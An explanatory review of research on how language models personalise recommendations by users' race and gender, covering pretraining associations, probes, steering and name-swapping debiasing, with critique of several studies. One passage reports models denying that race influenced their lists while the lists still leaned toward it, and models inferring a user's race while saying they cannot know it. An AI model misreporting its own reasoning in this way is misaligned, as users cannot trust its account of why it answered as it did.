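Kantharuban and colleagues tested whether chatbots respond differently to users who ask for their identity to be considered and users who only reveal it. They sent about 120,000 requests to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, asking for five universities or for five neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. The 2025 version of the paper uses responses from February of that year.

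Some prompts ended with a sentence such as "Keep in mind that I am Black." Others hinted at the user's race through dialect or through a sport, club, job or hobby. The rest gave no indication of race. The researchers didn't use names. They got the hints by asking each model what it associated with each group, then editing the answers by hand, so the test partly measures the models' reactions to their own stereotypes.

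To score the recommendations, they looked up the share of people of the user's race in each recommended place, using US government data. Averaging their results for universities over the seven models gives:

| User's race | Nothing revealed | Dialect | Associated activities | Race stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 79.7% | 79.2% | 81.0% | 81.3% |
| Black | 9.0% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 27.6% |
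| Hispanic | 10.4% | 12.5% | 14.0% | 32.4% |
| Asian | 3.9% | 4.0% | 4.7% | 8.6% |

The models responded much more to a stated identity than to hints. Dialect had almost no effect on college recommendations, apart from a slight one for Hispanic users. Mentioning activities associated with a group had a larger effect, especially on neighbourhood recommendations. When Black users revealed nothing about their identity, the places Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended had an 11% share of Black residents. That share rose to 31% when the users mentioned activities associated with their identity.

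Dialect had a clearer effect on the wording of the explanations. Although the students' grades and budgets followed the same distribution across dialects, the words most associated with Hispanic dialect included "lenient" (about admissions), and those most associated with Black dialect included "work" (about part-time jobs). A student could therefore get much the same list as others, but with an explanation written for a weak or low-income applicant.

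Users who state their race may get narrow recommendations. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to Black users contained only 7.8% of the Black population of the three cities, while those recommended by Gemini 1.5 Pro contained more than half. Llama evidently recommended the same few places to many people. These users had asked for their race to be considered, but they probably didn't want it to replace their other preferences.

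The researchers then asked each model, in the same conversation, whether the user's race had influenced the recommendations. When race was only implied, the models said yes at most 7.7% of the time. When they said no, their lists still leaned toward the user's race on average. GPT-4o recommended neighbourhoods with 15.9% Black residents to Black users when it denied any influence, compared with 12.5% when the user had revealed nothing. But for GPT-4o mini's college lists, the corresponding figures for Black users were almost equal, at 11.18% and 11.17%.

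Kantharuban and colleagues say that the models obfuscate the influence of race. This needn't be deliberate. A model may be unable to tell whether race affected its recommendations, because it doesn't have the list it would have given an otherwise identical user of another race. In either case, users can't reliably find out whether a chatbot was personalizing or stereotyping by asking it.

Removing every clue about users doesn't make the recommendations neutral. Users who revealed nothing got lists of universities whose students were on average 79.7% white, almost the same as white users got after stating their race. Only users of other races therefore had to mention their race to get lists that reflected it. This doesn't prove that the default lists served them worse, because the share of students of their own race is only one of many things that might matter to applicants, and some won't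 care about it. But if a site deletes names from its prompts, its default recommendations for new users may still suit some groups better than others.

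## Associations learned in pretraining

A model can pick up name effects from its training text if women's names, words such as "she" and certain topics tend to occur in the same passages. The text doesn't need to state that women like pop music or that men like football.

### How predicting words links a name to a topic

Suppose a model in pretraining receives the words "Sophie said that" and has to predict the next one. It converts the passage into a vector h (a list of numbers), and it has another vector u_w for each word w in its vocabulary. It gives w the probability

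P(w | passage) = exp(h · u_w) / Σ_v exp(h · u_v)

The product h · u_w tends to be larger when the two vectors point in similar directions. If the next word turns out to be "she", the training procedure adjusts the weights so that h moves roughly in the direction

u_she − Σ_v P(v | passage) × u_v

When a training sentence about Sophie continues with "she", training pushes h, the vector the model uses to predict the next word, toward the vector for "she" and away from the average of the vectors for the words the model expected. The model computes h partly from the vector for "Sophie", so that vector changes too. Sentences about Emily lead to similar changes, and after many of them the vectors for the two names become more alike.

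Names and topics can become linked in the same way, even if they never occur together. The table gives invented counts of how often four words occur near "he" and "she":

| | Near "he" | Near "she" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jack | 80 | 20 |
| Sophie | 20 | 80 |
| football | 70 | 30 |
| pop | 40 | 60 |

Each row is a vector with two numbers. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine with "football" is 0.99 for Jack and 0.61 for Sophie. The cosine with "pop" is 0.74 for Jack and 0.94 for Sophie. Jack's vector is closer to "football" and Sophie's is closer to "pop" only because of the pronouns around the names.

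A real corpus also links some names directly to topics. "Taylor", for example, occurs near pop music largely because of one singer. A language model's vectors contain thousands of numbers, and its later layers change them according to the context, but training still reinforces any association that helps with prediction. The model learns these name associations in the same way it learns that "penalty" and "striker" belong to football, so developers can't simply disable the mechanism.

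The table treats each name as a single unit, but models often split a name into several tokens. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) checked nearly 500,000 first names from Florida's voter register against the vocabularies of 12 model families. Only 4,052 names were a single token in all 12. Among the more frequent names, 64.8% of those typical of white men were a single token in at least one vocabulary, compared with 12.1% of those typical of Black women.

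Nayeem and Rafiei matched 200 single-token names with names of two or three tokens from the same gender and racial group, with similar frequency and length. In three models, the two kinds of name led to systematically different probabilities for adjectives such as "excellent" and "promising" in settings that included hiring and lending. The researchers couldn't see how often each name occurred in the training text. Single-token names may have occurred more often, so the difference could be due to exposure rather than to the splitting of names into tokens.

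### Early evidence from word embeddings

Researchers first found these associations in word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues added and subtracted vectors from embeddings trained on news articles to complete the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to", and got "homemaker".

In 2017, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan turned this into a statistical test, and they used names. For a name w and two sets of words A and B, they computed

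s(w) = (average cosine of w with A) − (average cosine of w with B)

On average, names typical of white Americans were more closely associated with pleasant words, relative to unpleasant ones, than names typical of Black Americans were. Men's names were closer to words about careers, and women's names to words about family. The test also picked up facts about the world, since the vectors for occupations reflected how many women worked in them.

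Researchers still use such lists. *RPAM* (2026), which proposes a newer measure of association, uses 32 names per group, including Jack and Emily in the first and Tyrone and Lakisha in the second. Its 25 unpleasant words include "jail", "prison" and "poverty". A name could become associated with these words because of what newspapers report on, even if no journalist writes badly of people with that name.

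### The argument for pretraining

The step from these findings to recommendations can be set out as an argument:

1. The training text associates names with topics.
2. The model encodes this association.
3. The model uses it when ranking items for a named user.
4. Other possible sources, such as post-training or patterns in users' clicks, don't account for the difference.
5. So the difference comes mainly from pretraining.

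Xu and colleagues reach this conclusion in a part of their study they call a traceback. They have some evidence for premises 2, 3 and 4 but none for premise 1, because they never examined the models' training text, which OpenAI and Meta have not published.

#### Name vectors

For premise 2, Xu and colleagues compared words using Llama 2's table of vectors. "Jack" had a similarity of 56% with "male" and 44% with "female", and "Sophie" had 54% with "female" and 46% with "male". These differences are larger than they look. For groups of names, the researchers convert cosines to percentages with softmax, which can't give more than 88% because cosines range from −1 to 1. If they used the same conversion for single names, Jack's cosine with "male" was 0.24 higher than with "female". By comparison, two random vectors of 4,096 numbers, the length of Llama 2's vectors, usually have a cosine within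 0.03 of zero.

The model therefore seems to associate these names with gender. But premise 2 is about names and topics, and the researchers don't report how close "Jack" is to "football", or test whether names with more strongly gendered vectors change the rankings more. The closest they come to such a test is when they tried to make Llama 2 fairer, and the distances between the groups' vectors shrank as they fine-tuned it. However, they measured those distances after using t-SNE, a method for visualizing data, which doesn't preserve distances reliably.

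Embeddings can also be poor predictors of how a model behaves. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which bias measured in embeddings didn't correlate strongly with bias in how models performed tasks.

#### The probe

Xu and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the group of a name from the embedding of an item the model recommended for that name. They concluded from the probe's accuracy that the models can infer sensitive attributes from names. But if Jack gets more football stories than Sophie, the probe will do better than chance whether the model inferred Jack's gender, linked "Jack" directly to football or did something else. Its accuracy shows that the group can be predicted from the rankings, which the differences in topics had already shown.

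The probe's accuracy is also less impressive than the paper suggests:

| | ChatGPT, news | ChatGPT, jobs | Llama 2, news | Llama 2, jobs | Chance, according to the paper | Always guessing the largest group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 66.7% | 55.2% | 83.3% | 91.6% | 50.0% | 51% |
| Race | 65.9% | 64.5% | 77.7% | 66.6% | 33.3% | at least 56% |
| Continent | 51.0% | 50.5% | 46.6% | 53.3% | 20.0% | 51% |

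The last column is based on the paper's lists of names, in which 1,075 of 2,108 names are European. If the test data had the same mix, a probe that always predicted "Europe" would have been right 51% of the time, about as often as the trained probe. Xu and colleagues don't state whether they balanced the groups. The gender results don't have this problem, and they are strong for Llama 2.

#### Rankings without a browsing history

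To test premise 3, the researchers removed the browsing history and asked for five news items for "the user named" Jack, Sophie and so on. Across six topics, the gap between men's and women's names had a correlation of 0.966 with the gap when the prompt included a history.

The 95% confidence interval, based on only six topics, runs from about 0.72 to nearly 1, so the two patterns are very probably similar. But the correlation doesn't show whether the gaps are equally large, because it would be the same if every gap had shrunk to a tenth of its size. The prompt contained no list of news items to choose from, so the model apparently had to make up its own. This makes the result more informative in one respect, because the skew can't depend on which headlines were on a list.

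The result is good evidence that a name alone can produce the skew, but it doesn't show whether the model learned this in pretraining or post-training. The ChatGPT models had already been through both stages when the researchers tested them, and removing the history would not have removed a bias learned in either one.

*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) further supports premise 3. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B guess people's occupations from short biographies and varied the first name. The model recognised pastors more often if they had a typically male name, and dietitians more often if they had a typically female one. The names affected its guesses even though the biographies were much better evidence of occupation. However, the names belonged to people described in a text, not to users.

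#### The comparison with collaborative filtering

One rival source is the behaviour of users. If men and women click on different things, a system that learns from clicks will treat them differently without any help from a text corpus. This is why Xu and colleagues compared ChatGPT with the recommenders DCN and GRU4Rec. ChatGPT's U was higher for gender, race and continent in both news and jobs, by between 38% and 474% over the less fair of the two. (The absolute values are doubtful, for the reasons given earlier.)

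The comparison was biased toward this result. The conventional recommenders received a gender label that the probe had guessed from each user's clicks. They already had those clicks, so the label gave them almost no new information to learn from, and switching it would then change their recommendations little. With users' real genders, U might have been higher.

Even a fair comparison could show only that ChatGPT is less fair than a system trained on clicks. The unfairness could still come from almost any source, including post-training. The evidence for premise 4 is therefore weak, and post-training is the more serious rival explanation.

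### What the training text contains

Premise 1 is testable because a few developers publish their models' training data, including the Allen Institute for AI (OLMo) and the research group EleutherAI (Pythia).

Thaler and colleagues studied the first OLMo 7B and its training corpus, Dolma, which has about three trillion tokens. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted gendered words such as "he", "she", "uncle" and "aunt" in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 occupations occurred more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

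They then had the base model complete sentences such as "On a typical day, the plumber" and counted the texts that contained words for only one gender. Occupations with a higher share of women in the corpus generally had a higher share in the model's texts, and this held across different prompts and sampling settings. On average, the model's share of women was 8.5 percentage points lower than the corpus share. This was mostly a general shift toward men, although Thaler and colleagues call it amplification. Women's share fell by 15.7 points in farming, fishing and forestry, but also by 5.6 points in personal care, a stereotypically female field. It rose in only one of the 22 sectors, cleaning. The two shares also aren't quite comparable, because the corpus share counts words in sentences, while the model's share counts whole texts and leaves out those that mention both genders.

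In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (November 2026), Yahia, Zhou and colleagues tracked the association through training by testing more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points. Each test pairs a sentence such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" with the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence, after adjusting for length.

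To compare the model with its corpus, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and it rises by 1 each time they occur together twice as often. For every pair of sentences, the researchers subtracted the PMI of "Italy" and "diligent" from the PMI of "Italy" and "lazy", counting two words as occurring together if they were up to 40 words apart. They checked whether the model's preference was stronger when the PMI difference in the corpus was larger, controlling for word frequency and sentence length.

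Before training there was no such relationship. From step 2,000 onward it was positive and statistically significant in both OLMo 2 and Pythia, and in OLMo 2 it stayed fairly stable through the later stages. The bias scores of the smallest OLMo 2 model rose most steeply in the first 7% of pretraining, while its general language ability was also improving quickly. This is weak evidence that the model learned its stereotypes from word patterns in the corpus, since many things improve early in training. The comparison across sentences is much better evidence for this.

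Before training, with random weights, OLMo 2 1B preferred the stereotyped sentence in 57% of the gender pairs and 21% of the religion pairs. The cause must lie in the sentences, perhaps in how their words split into tokens, so 50% is not a neutral baseline. The change from the starting score is more informative than the score itself. By step 20,000, the score had risen from 57% to 63% for gender, from 38% to 51% for nationality and from 47% to 71% for socioeconomic status.

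Editing the training data tests its effect more directly than counting words in it. In 2023, when EleutherAI introduced its Pythia models, Stella Biderman and colleagues repeated the last part of pretraining with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones, and the models' gender bias fell. This is evidence that the training data contributes to the bias, at least for pronouns.

None of this research tests premise 1 in the form the argument needs. It covers pronouns, nationalities and occupations, but not how often "Sophie" occurs near pop music or "Kwame" near politics. Researchers could test this fairly simply with an open model by counting how often each of 2,000 names occurs near each topic, then checking whether a name's own counts predict the model's rankings for that name better than the average counts for its gender do. A woman's name that occurs mostly in sports reports would be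 especially informative.

### Where word counts fail to predict the model

Models trained on the same text can still differ in their bias scores. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Overall bias scores were close, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4 points. That category has only 72 sentence pairs, so the difference amounts to 14 pairs. Word counts can't explain these differences, because the corpus was the same.

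Changing the corpus also has less predictable effects than the pretraining argument might suggest. Yahia and colleagues examined 25 models with a billion parameters, each trained on a different selection of data. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% in both of their tests, but the race score rose in one test and fell in the other. They also report results for mixtures of two corpora, Dolma and DCLM:

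| Share of DCLM | Bias score |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 60.97% |
| 25% | 61.82% |
| 50% | 61.40% |
| 75% | 63.49% |
| 100% | 61.92% |

If bias simply followed the counts, we would expect the mixtures to fall between the two pure corpora, but the score peaks at 75% DCLM. That peak could easily be due to chance, because the researchers used one seed per mixture, and in the Pythia models changing only the seed produced a standard deviation of 0.84 points in this score. Many of the effects of removing a source could also be due to chance, so these experiments are weaker evidence against the corpus explanation than they first appear.

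Post-training can change the gender associations a model learned in pretraining. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had OLMo 3 7B write stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying their gender. They tested the base model and the model after each of three post-training stages: fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31, 2.77 and 3.14 times as high after these stages as in the base model. If the base model wrote about a woman half the time, the share would rise to 70%, 73% and 76%.

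The example answers don't explain this. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male words in the 2.1 million examples, and mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly male. Someone who looked only at those mentions would have predicted more men.

Different prompts may explain part of the jump. The base model can't follow instructions, so Gadhia and colleagues gave it a first-person description to continue, while they asked the later versions for a story. The confidence intervals for the three stages overlap, so the steady rise from stage to stage is less certain than the rise from the base model.

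In preference training, a model learns from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers, so counting words in the data may be the wrong way to predict the effect. Thaler and colleagues found that male words outnumbered female words in both kinds of answer in the preference data for the first OLMo, but by less in the preferred answers (an average imbalance of 12.8%, compared with 20.4% in the rejected ones). Training on these pairs could therefore push a model toward writing about women, even though most of the gendered words in them are male.

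### Post-training can reduce, add or hide bias

The best evidence that post-training reduces name effects comes from OpenAI. Across four models and several tasks, Eloundou and colleagues found that harmful stereotypes linked to the user's name were roughly three to twelve times as large before reinforcement learning as after it. For example, when asked "What is 44:4" before this stage, GPT-4o mini described a ratio of adults to infants for Melissa, but chromosomes and genetic algorithms for Anthony. The finished model's answer to both was that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

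This pair of answers also suggests that some of the reduction may have come from greater accuracy, without any change in what the model associates with Melissa. A correct answer to a sum cannot reflect a stereotype. Greater accuracy would help less with rankings, where several orders can be equally good.

The models that Eloundou and colleagues call "before" had already been fine-tuned on example answers, so the comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. It doesn't show how much of the bias in those models came from pretraining and how much from this fine-tuning.

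In OLMo, post-training changed the overall level of gender bias more than its pattern across occupations. After fine-tuning on examples, the first OLMo's share of women was 10.5 percentage points higher than the pretraining corpus's, and after preference training it was 27.1 points higher. Women's share rose least in jobs stereotypically held by men. OLMo 3 also kept its stereotypes about occupations. In a statistical model that pooled all the training stages, a carpenter had less than a hundredth of an artist's odds of being a woman, and a secretary had eight times an artist's odds.

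Post-training can also create a difference in how a model writes about men and women. When Gadhia and colleagues specified the worker's gender, the base model's stories about women were slightly more varied in content than its stories about men (by 0.23 standard deviations). After each stage of post-training, the stories about men were 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations more varied than the base model's, while the increase for women was at most 0.27. This reversed the gap, so the finished model's stories about women were less varied than its stories about men.

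Yahia and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of three small models and found that post-training changed the preferences they measured very little. The average preference for stereotyped sentences about professions rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, but fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. For sentences about race, it fell slightly in all three.

They also tested whether the finished models still represented the stereotypes as the base models did. They added random noise to the vector for the group's word, such as "Italy", which weakened the model's preference. Then they restored part of the lost information by copying in internal activity recorded from an undisturbed run. Activity from the base model worked about as well in the finished model as the finished model's own activity.

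Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, studied individual connections in GPT-2 and Llama 2. They found that the connections most important for bias changed after fine-tuning, even when the new training text had nothing to do with bias. This differs from what Yahia and colleagues found but is compatible with it, because they looked at whole layers and word positions, and the same layer can carry the same information through different connections.

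The contrast with OpenAI's result probably has more to do with what the researchers measured. Eloundou and colleagues judged the answers users would see, while Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities of ready-made sentences. Post-training could teach a model not to express a stereotype in its answers while leaving the underlying association almost intact. The models also differed greatly in size, and OpenAI may have trained its models more thoroughly against bias.

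A ranking resembles both measurements, because the user sees it as an answer but it can depend on small differences in probability between headlines. Researchers could measure the effect of post-training by testing the base and finished versions of one open model on the same names. They could give both versions an opening such as "Sophie clicked on the headline", compute the probability of each headline as the continuation, and see how far the order changes when the name is Jack. With this method, the base model wouldn't need to follow an instruction to rank the headlines.

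## How a model infers who the user is, and what happens when that is blocked

Researchers can't tell from the rankings alone whether a model links the name Sophie directly to pop music or first infers that the user is probably a woman. With open models, they can also examine the internal activity behind an answer and change that activity to see whether the answer changes.

### Probes, surprisal and steering

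At each layer, a model represents every token of the prompt as a vector of several thousand numbers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on such vectors. To build one for gender, they give the model many texts by users whose gender they know and record the vectors. They then fit a weight vector w_g and a constant b_g for each gender g, so that the formula

P(g | h) = exp(w_g · h + b_g) / Σ_k exp(w_k · h + b_k)

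gives the right answer as often as possible. For a new user, they insert the vector h from that user's conversation.

An accurate probe proves that h contains information about gender, but not that the model uses it. A probe could probably also detect whether a prompt is in capital letters, even if capitals never affect the ranking. Xu and colleagues' probe doesn't show that h contains information about gender, because its input was the recommended items and not the model's activity while it processed the name.

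Researchers can use surprisal to measure what a model infers about a user without an extra classifier. They add an unfinished sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" and check the probability the model assigns to each continuation. The surprisal of a word is −ln P(word), so a more expected word has a lower surprisal. If the model gives "female" a probability of 0.6 and "male" 0.2, their surprisals are 0.51 and 1.61. Checking which surprisal is lower shows only which group comes first, not by how much, since "female" would also come first with a probability of 0.31 against 0.30.

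Steering turns the probe into an intervention. While the model is working, researchers replace h with

h′ = h + N × w_g

where N sets the strength. This raises the probe's score for group g by N × |w_g|². If the model's answers change too, the direction w_g has an effect on them, so the result is causal.

These methods can reveal an estimate that the model never states. Suppose a user who has been writing about miso soup asks "What is my race?" Post-training may have taught the model to reply that it can't know, but its vectors may still represent the user as probably Asian. That estimate can affect the next story or recipe the model writes for them.

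### Miso soup and clothing design

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, used all three methods on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They built 14,000 conversations from templates. In each, a simulated user introduces themselves and then asks for advice six times about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some users stated their age, gender, race or socioeconomic status in the introduction, and others did not. Users asked about either neutral items, such as bread, or items stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup with Asian people. The users had no names, so the cues were more like a browsing history than a name.

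The researchers trained their probes only on the introductions, with an extra "no information" class for users who had stated nothing. In the later layers, the probes classified the introductions perfectly. The researchers then applied the probes as the conversations went on.

After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, the probe classified 98.8% of Gemma's users as Asian, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama, the share rose from zero to 24.6%. None of these users had mentioned their race. When they asked directly what their race was, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. But when one of them asked for a story about a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

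A probe can be wrong on text unlike its training data. After neutral conversations, Gemma's probes gave increasingly random results for most attributes, and for age both Gemma's and Llama's tended to output "child". The race probe may also have responded to Asian food in the conversation without the model having inferred anything about the user. Similarly, Llama could have written the K-pop story by continuing the theme of the earlier messages. Sophie's case involves the same two routes, an inference about the user and a direct response to the text, and the probe doesn't fully separate them.

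The models mostly retained an identity that the user had stated. After six neutral rounds, the stated age group had the lowest surprisal in about 90% of conversations in all three models, and the stated socioeconomic status did in at least 99%. The models retained the stated gender less often, in as low as 69% of conversations for Gemma.

Stereotyped topics could override a stated identity. For non-binary users, white users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, Gemma's probe classified the user as the stereotyped group in 56.4% to 74.2% of conversations and as the stated one in 23.9% to 39.3%. Llama's probe misclassified users' gender up to 38.6% of the time. In one example, a man told Gemma he was male and then discussed clothing design, and the model then treated him as a woman. For gender, stereotyped topics also affected Gemma's answers. When users asked for advice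 or creative writing, mentions of the stereotyped gender rose by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points.

Neplenbroek and colleagues then steered the models toward the group the user had stated. After steering, that group had the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of conversations, and for many groups in every conversation. The models also mentioned the group more often in their answers. This is causal evidence that the direction affects what the models write. But when the researchers set N too high, the answers degraded until they contained only the group's name.

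Steering toward "no information" mostly failed. When users had not stated their identity, the models' answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group more often than before steering. This may be because adding N × w_none changes the score for "Asian" by N × (w_none · w_Asian), which is negative only if the two vectors point in roughly opposite directions. If they don't, the information about race remains. Subtracting the Asian direction would remove it more directly.

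### Reducing bias without losing the ability to recognise groups

If a model uses the same internal mechanisms to recognise Lakisha as a Black woman's name and to stereotype people who have it, removing one would damage the other. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested this in Gemma 2 9B. They gave the model lists of eight words and asked it to label each by race or gender. Some lists contained names, and others contained occupations, which have no correct label. The model labelled 87.3% of names correctly by gender and 94.9% by race.

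To find the machinery, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to a narrow kind of text. They selected up to 100 features per layer in two ways. The attribution method estimates how much each feature contributes to the model's answer, while the correlation method looks for features that are active when a given group is involved. They then set the selected features to zero and measured how unevenly the model assigned groups to occupations:

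KL(P‖R) = Σ_c P(c) × ln [P(c) / R(c)]

P(c) is the share of labels that went to group c, and R(c) is the share under an even split. The result is zero if the labels are evenly divided.

Removing the features that contributed most to the gender labels for names reduced the gender skew in occupations by 6.1% and raised accuracy on names by 0.8%. The equivalent step for race reduced the skew by 34.2% and lowered accuracy by 2.1%. Skew is measured here as KL divergence, and a 6.1% reduction is small. If the model labelled 80% of engineers as men, that reduction would lower the share to about 79%, while a 34.2% reduction would lower it to about 75%. Most occupations showed no change in gender skew. The race labels became more even for engineers and developers but less even for janitors and carpenters.

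Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotyping and recognition are independent mechanisms, but their causal results support a weaker conclusion. They removed the features that were supposed to matter most for labelling names, yet the model labelled names about as well without them. It must have had other ways to recognise a name, so the test shows that recognition is hard to disrupt, and only partly that it is separate from bias. Removing other sets of features had much worse results. Removing one correlation-based set lowered accuracy on race by 14.5% and barely reduced the skew, and removing only the features that both methods had selected could increase the race skew by over 95%.

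The attribution method also increased the skew when the model had to match occupations to levels of education. The skew, measured here against US labour statistics, rose by 75.5% because the model began answering "Bachelor's" for almost everything. The correlation method reduced it by 30.7%.

Chandna and colleagues, who traced bias to particular connections in GPT-2 and Llama 2, also checked what else those connections do. They replaced the activity along the most important connections with activity from when the model processed a more neutral sentence, such as one about a broadcaster instead of a doctor. They then tested how well the models could judge whether sentences are grammatical and find the names of people, places and organisations in a text.

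| Model | Type of bias | Change in bias | Change in grammar score | Change in name-finding score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | Nationality | −30% to −36% | −18% to −23% | −13% to −20% |
| GPT-2 Small | Gender | −20% to −22% | −1% to −3% | −3% |
| Llama 2 | Nationality | −9% to −35% | 0% to −2% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Gender | −25% to −29% | −6% to −7% | −4% to −6% |

The ranges cover two sentence patterns. These results are also causal, and the damage to other abilities varies from negligible to severe. In GPT-2 Large, the same procedure raised one of the four bias scores by 9%.

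### Race information across many units

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) looked for representations of race and ethnicity in individual neurons, the smallest units of a model's layers. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, then searched the last four layers for neurons whose output pointed in the same direction as the probe's weights. They interpreted each neuron by checking which words it made more probable.

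No single unit was found for each group. One neuron in Llama's last layer promotes Chinese surnames such as Huang and Wang, and another promotes "Chinese" and "Beijing". Others respond to languages, countries or colonial history. A surname could therefore affect a model through several of these associations at once, including geographic ones that have little to do with the user.

To test whether these neurons affect the models' predictions, Hu and colleagues had the models predict patients' race from clinical-note sentences that mentioned only a language or country. Llama labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. The researchers then reversed the activity of the neurons associated with the wrong answer and multiplied it by five. This corrected all of Qwen's wrong labels, about 80% of Llama's and 75% of Mistral's. When they multiplied the activity by 20 instead, Qwen's answer was "unknown"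 in 63% of cases.

This shows that the neurons affect which label the model writes. It is weaker evidence that they caused the original mistakes, because suppressing the word "Asian" would stop a model from writing it regardless of the patient's background. Neurons tied to explicit race labels had a much larger effect than those tied to countries and languages. The researchers think other parts of the network compensate when an indirect association is blocked. They did not test whether any of these neurons affect a diagnosis or treatment.

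The two accounts of where bias sits are less contradictory than they sound. Chandna and colleagues call it highly localised, but in GPT-2 Small and Llama 2 they had to remove up to 40% of the top connections to reduce their bias measure by 90%. Hu and colleagues searched only four layers, so their results can't show how much of the information lies elsewhere. Both results suggest that a developer is unlikely to find one small component that holds the user's race and can be switched off.

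All these experiments used models with at most about 9 billion parameters, and none had a model rank items for a user. They show that models can represent a user's probable group and that these representations can change what a model writes. No one has tested whether they also move Sophie's pop story to the top. A researcher could check by steering an open model toward "male" while it ranks the news for Sophie. If she then got Jack's order, inferred gender would be a likely cause, whereas if her order stayed the same, a direct link between name and topic would be more plausible.

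### Deleting the name or telling the model to ignore it

A remedy can also test where a difference comes from. The simplest remedy is deleting the name from the prompt. If Jack and Sophie have the same history and the same candidates, their prompts become identical, so the model gives each ranking the same probability for Jack as for Sophie.

Deleting the name confirms that it triggered the difference but reveals little about the source of that difference. The result would be the same whether the model learned the association in pretraining or post-training, and whether or not it inferred gender along the way. Deletion also leaves the other cues in place. The conversations about hobbies and food suggest that a model could estimate the user's gender or race from the browsing history alone.

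Telling the model to ignore the name would be more informative. If the instruction worked, the association would still be in the weights, since it would still affect users without the instruction, so the result would show that the model can control whether it uses the association. Xu and colleagues write that prompts of this kind have limited success against name effects, but they didn't test a plain instruction. The closest method they tested is prompt tuning, in which a training procedure searches for a prompt that makes the rankings fairer. It came second of five methods on news and fourth on jobs, and it had the lowest accuracy in most of the comparisons.

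OpenAI's finding, described earlier, is better evidence that instructions can help. Harmful stereotypes were about half as common when the name came with a message playing down its relevance. But the model also received the names in different formats in that comparison, so the message may not have caused the whole reduction.

### Fine-tuning on swapped names

Xu and colleagues propose retraining the model so that names stop mattering. Their method has two stages. In the first, they take the rankings the model produced for each name and form pairs of items, one ranked above the other. A small network receives the embeddings of both items and predicts the group of the name:

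ẑ = MLP(e(i_j) ‖ e(i_m))

Here i_j is the higher item, i_m is the lower one, and ‖ joins their embeddings end to end as input to the network. For example, if football ranks above pop in most lists for men's names, the network learns to predict "male" from that pair. The researchers use this network to select N names from each group.

In the second stage, they put each selected name into the name slot of every training prompt. A prompt with a reader's history and the story that reader clicked becomes one prompt for Jack, one for Sophie and so on, all with the same correct answer. They then fine-tune Llama 2 on these copies. Because the name no longer helps predict the click, training does not push the model to rely on it.

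According to the text, the first stage selects the names whose group is easiest to infer from the rankings, but the printed formula selects the hardest. It picks the names with the highest cross-entropy, which is −ln of the probability the network gave to the correct group. A name whose correct group got a probability of 0.9 scores 0.11, and one whose correct group got 0.4 scores 0.92, so the formula would choose the second. The introduction also describes the selected names as "hard". Anyone repeating the method would have to choose between the two versions, since the one in the text would select Jack and the formula might select Robin.

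The table gives results for the top five positions. A lower U means a smaller difference between groups, and a higher NDCG means a more accurate ranking.

| Method | U, jobs by race | NDCG, jobs by race | U, news by gender | NDCG, news by gender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on answers from ChatGPT | 0.0627 | 0.5454 | 0.0379 | 0.6022 |
| More weight on unpopular items | 0.0267 | 0.6686 | 0.0412 | 0.6110 |
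| Swapping labels such as "white" | 0.0235 | 0.6785 | 0.0498 | 0.6016 |
| Prompt tuning | 0.0459 | 0.5401 | 0.0276 | 0.5957 |
| Swapping selected names | 0.0190 | 0.6749 | 0.0219 | 0.5960 |

For job recommendations by race, swapping names reduced U to 0.0190, 19% lower than the best alternative's 0.0235, and lowered accuracy by about 0.5%. Xu and colleagues report that the improvement is statistically significant, but both values of U are close to the 0.015 that chance alone would produce under the assumptions made earlier.

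The comparison with swapped labels is the most useful, because the two methods differ mainly in what fills the slot. For news by gender, U was less than half as high with names as with labels. Evidently, learning to treat "male" and "female" alike doesn't always lead a model to treat Jack and Sophie alike. For jobs by race, labels worked almost as well as names.

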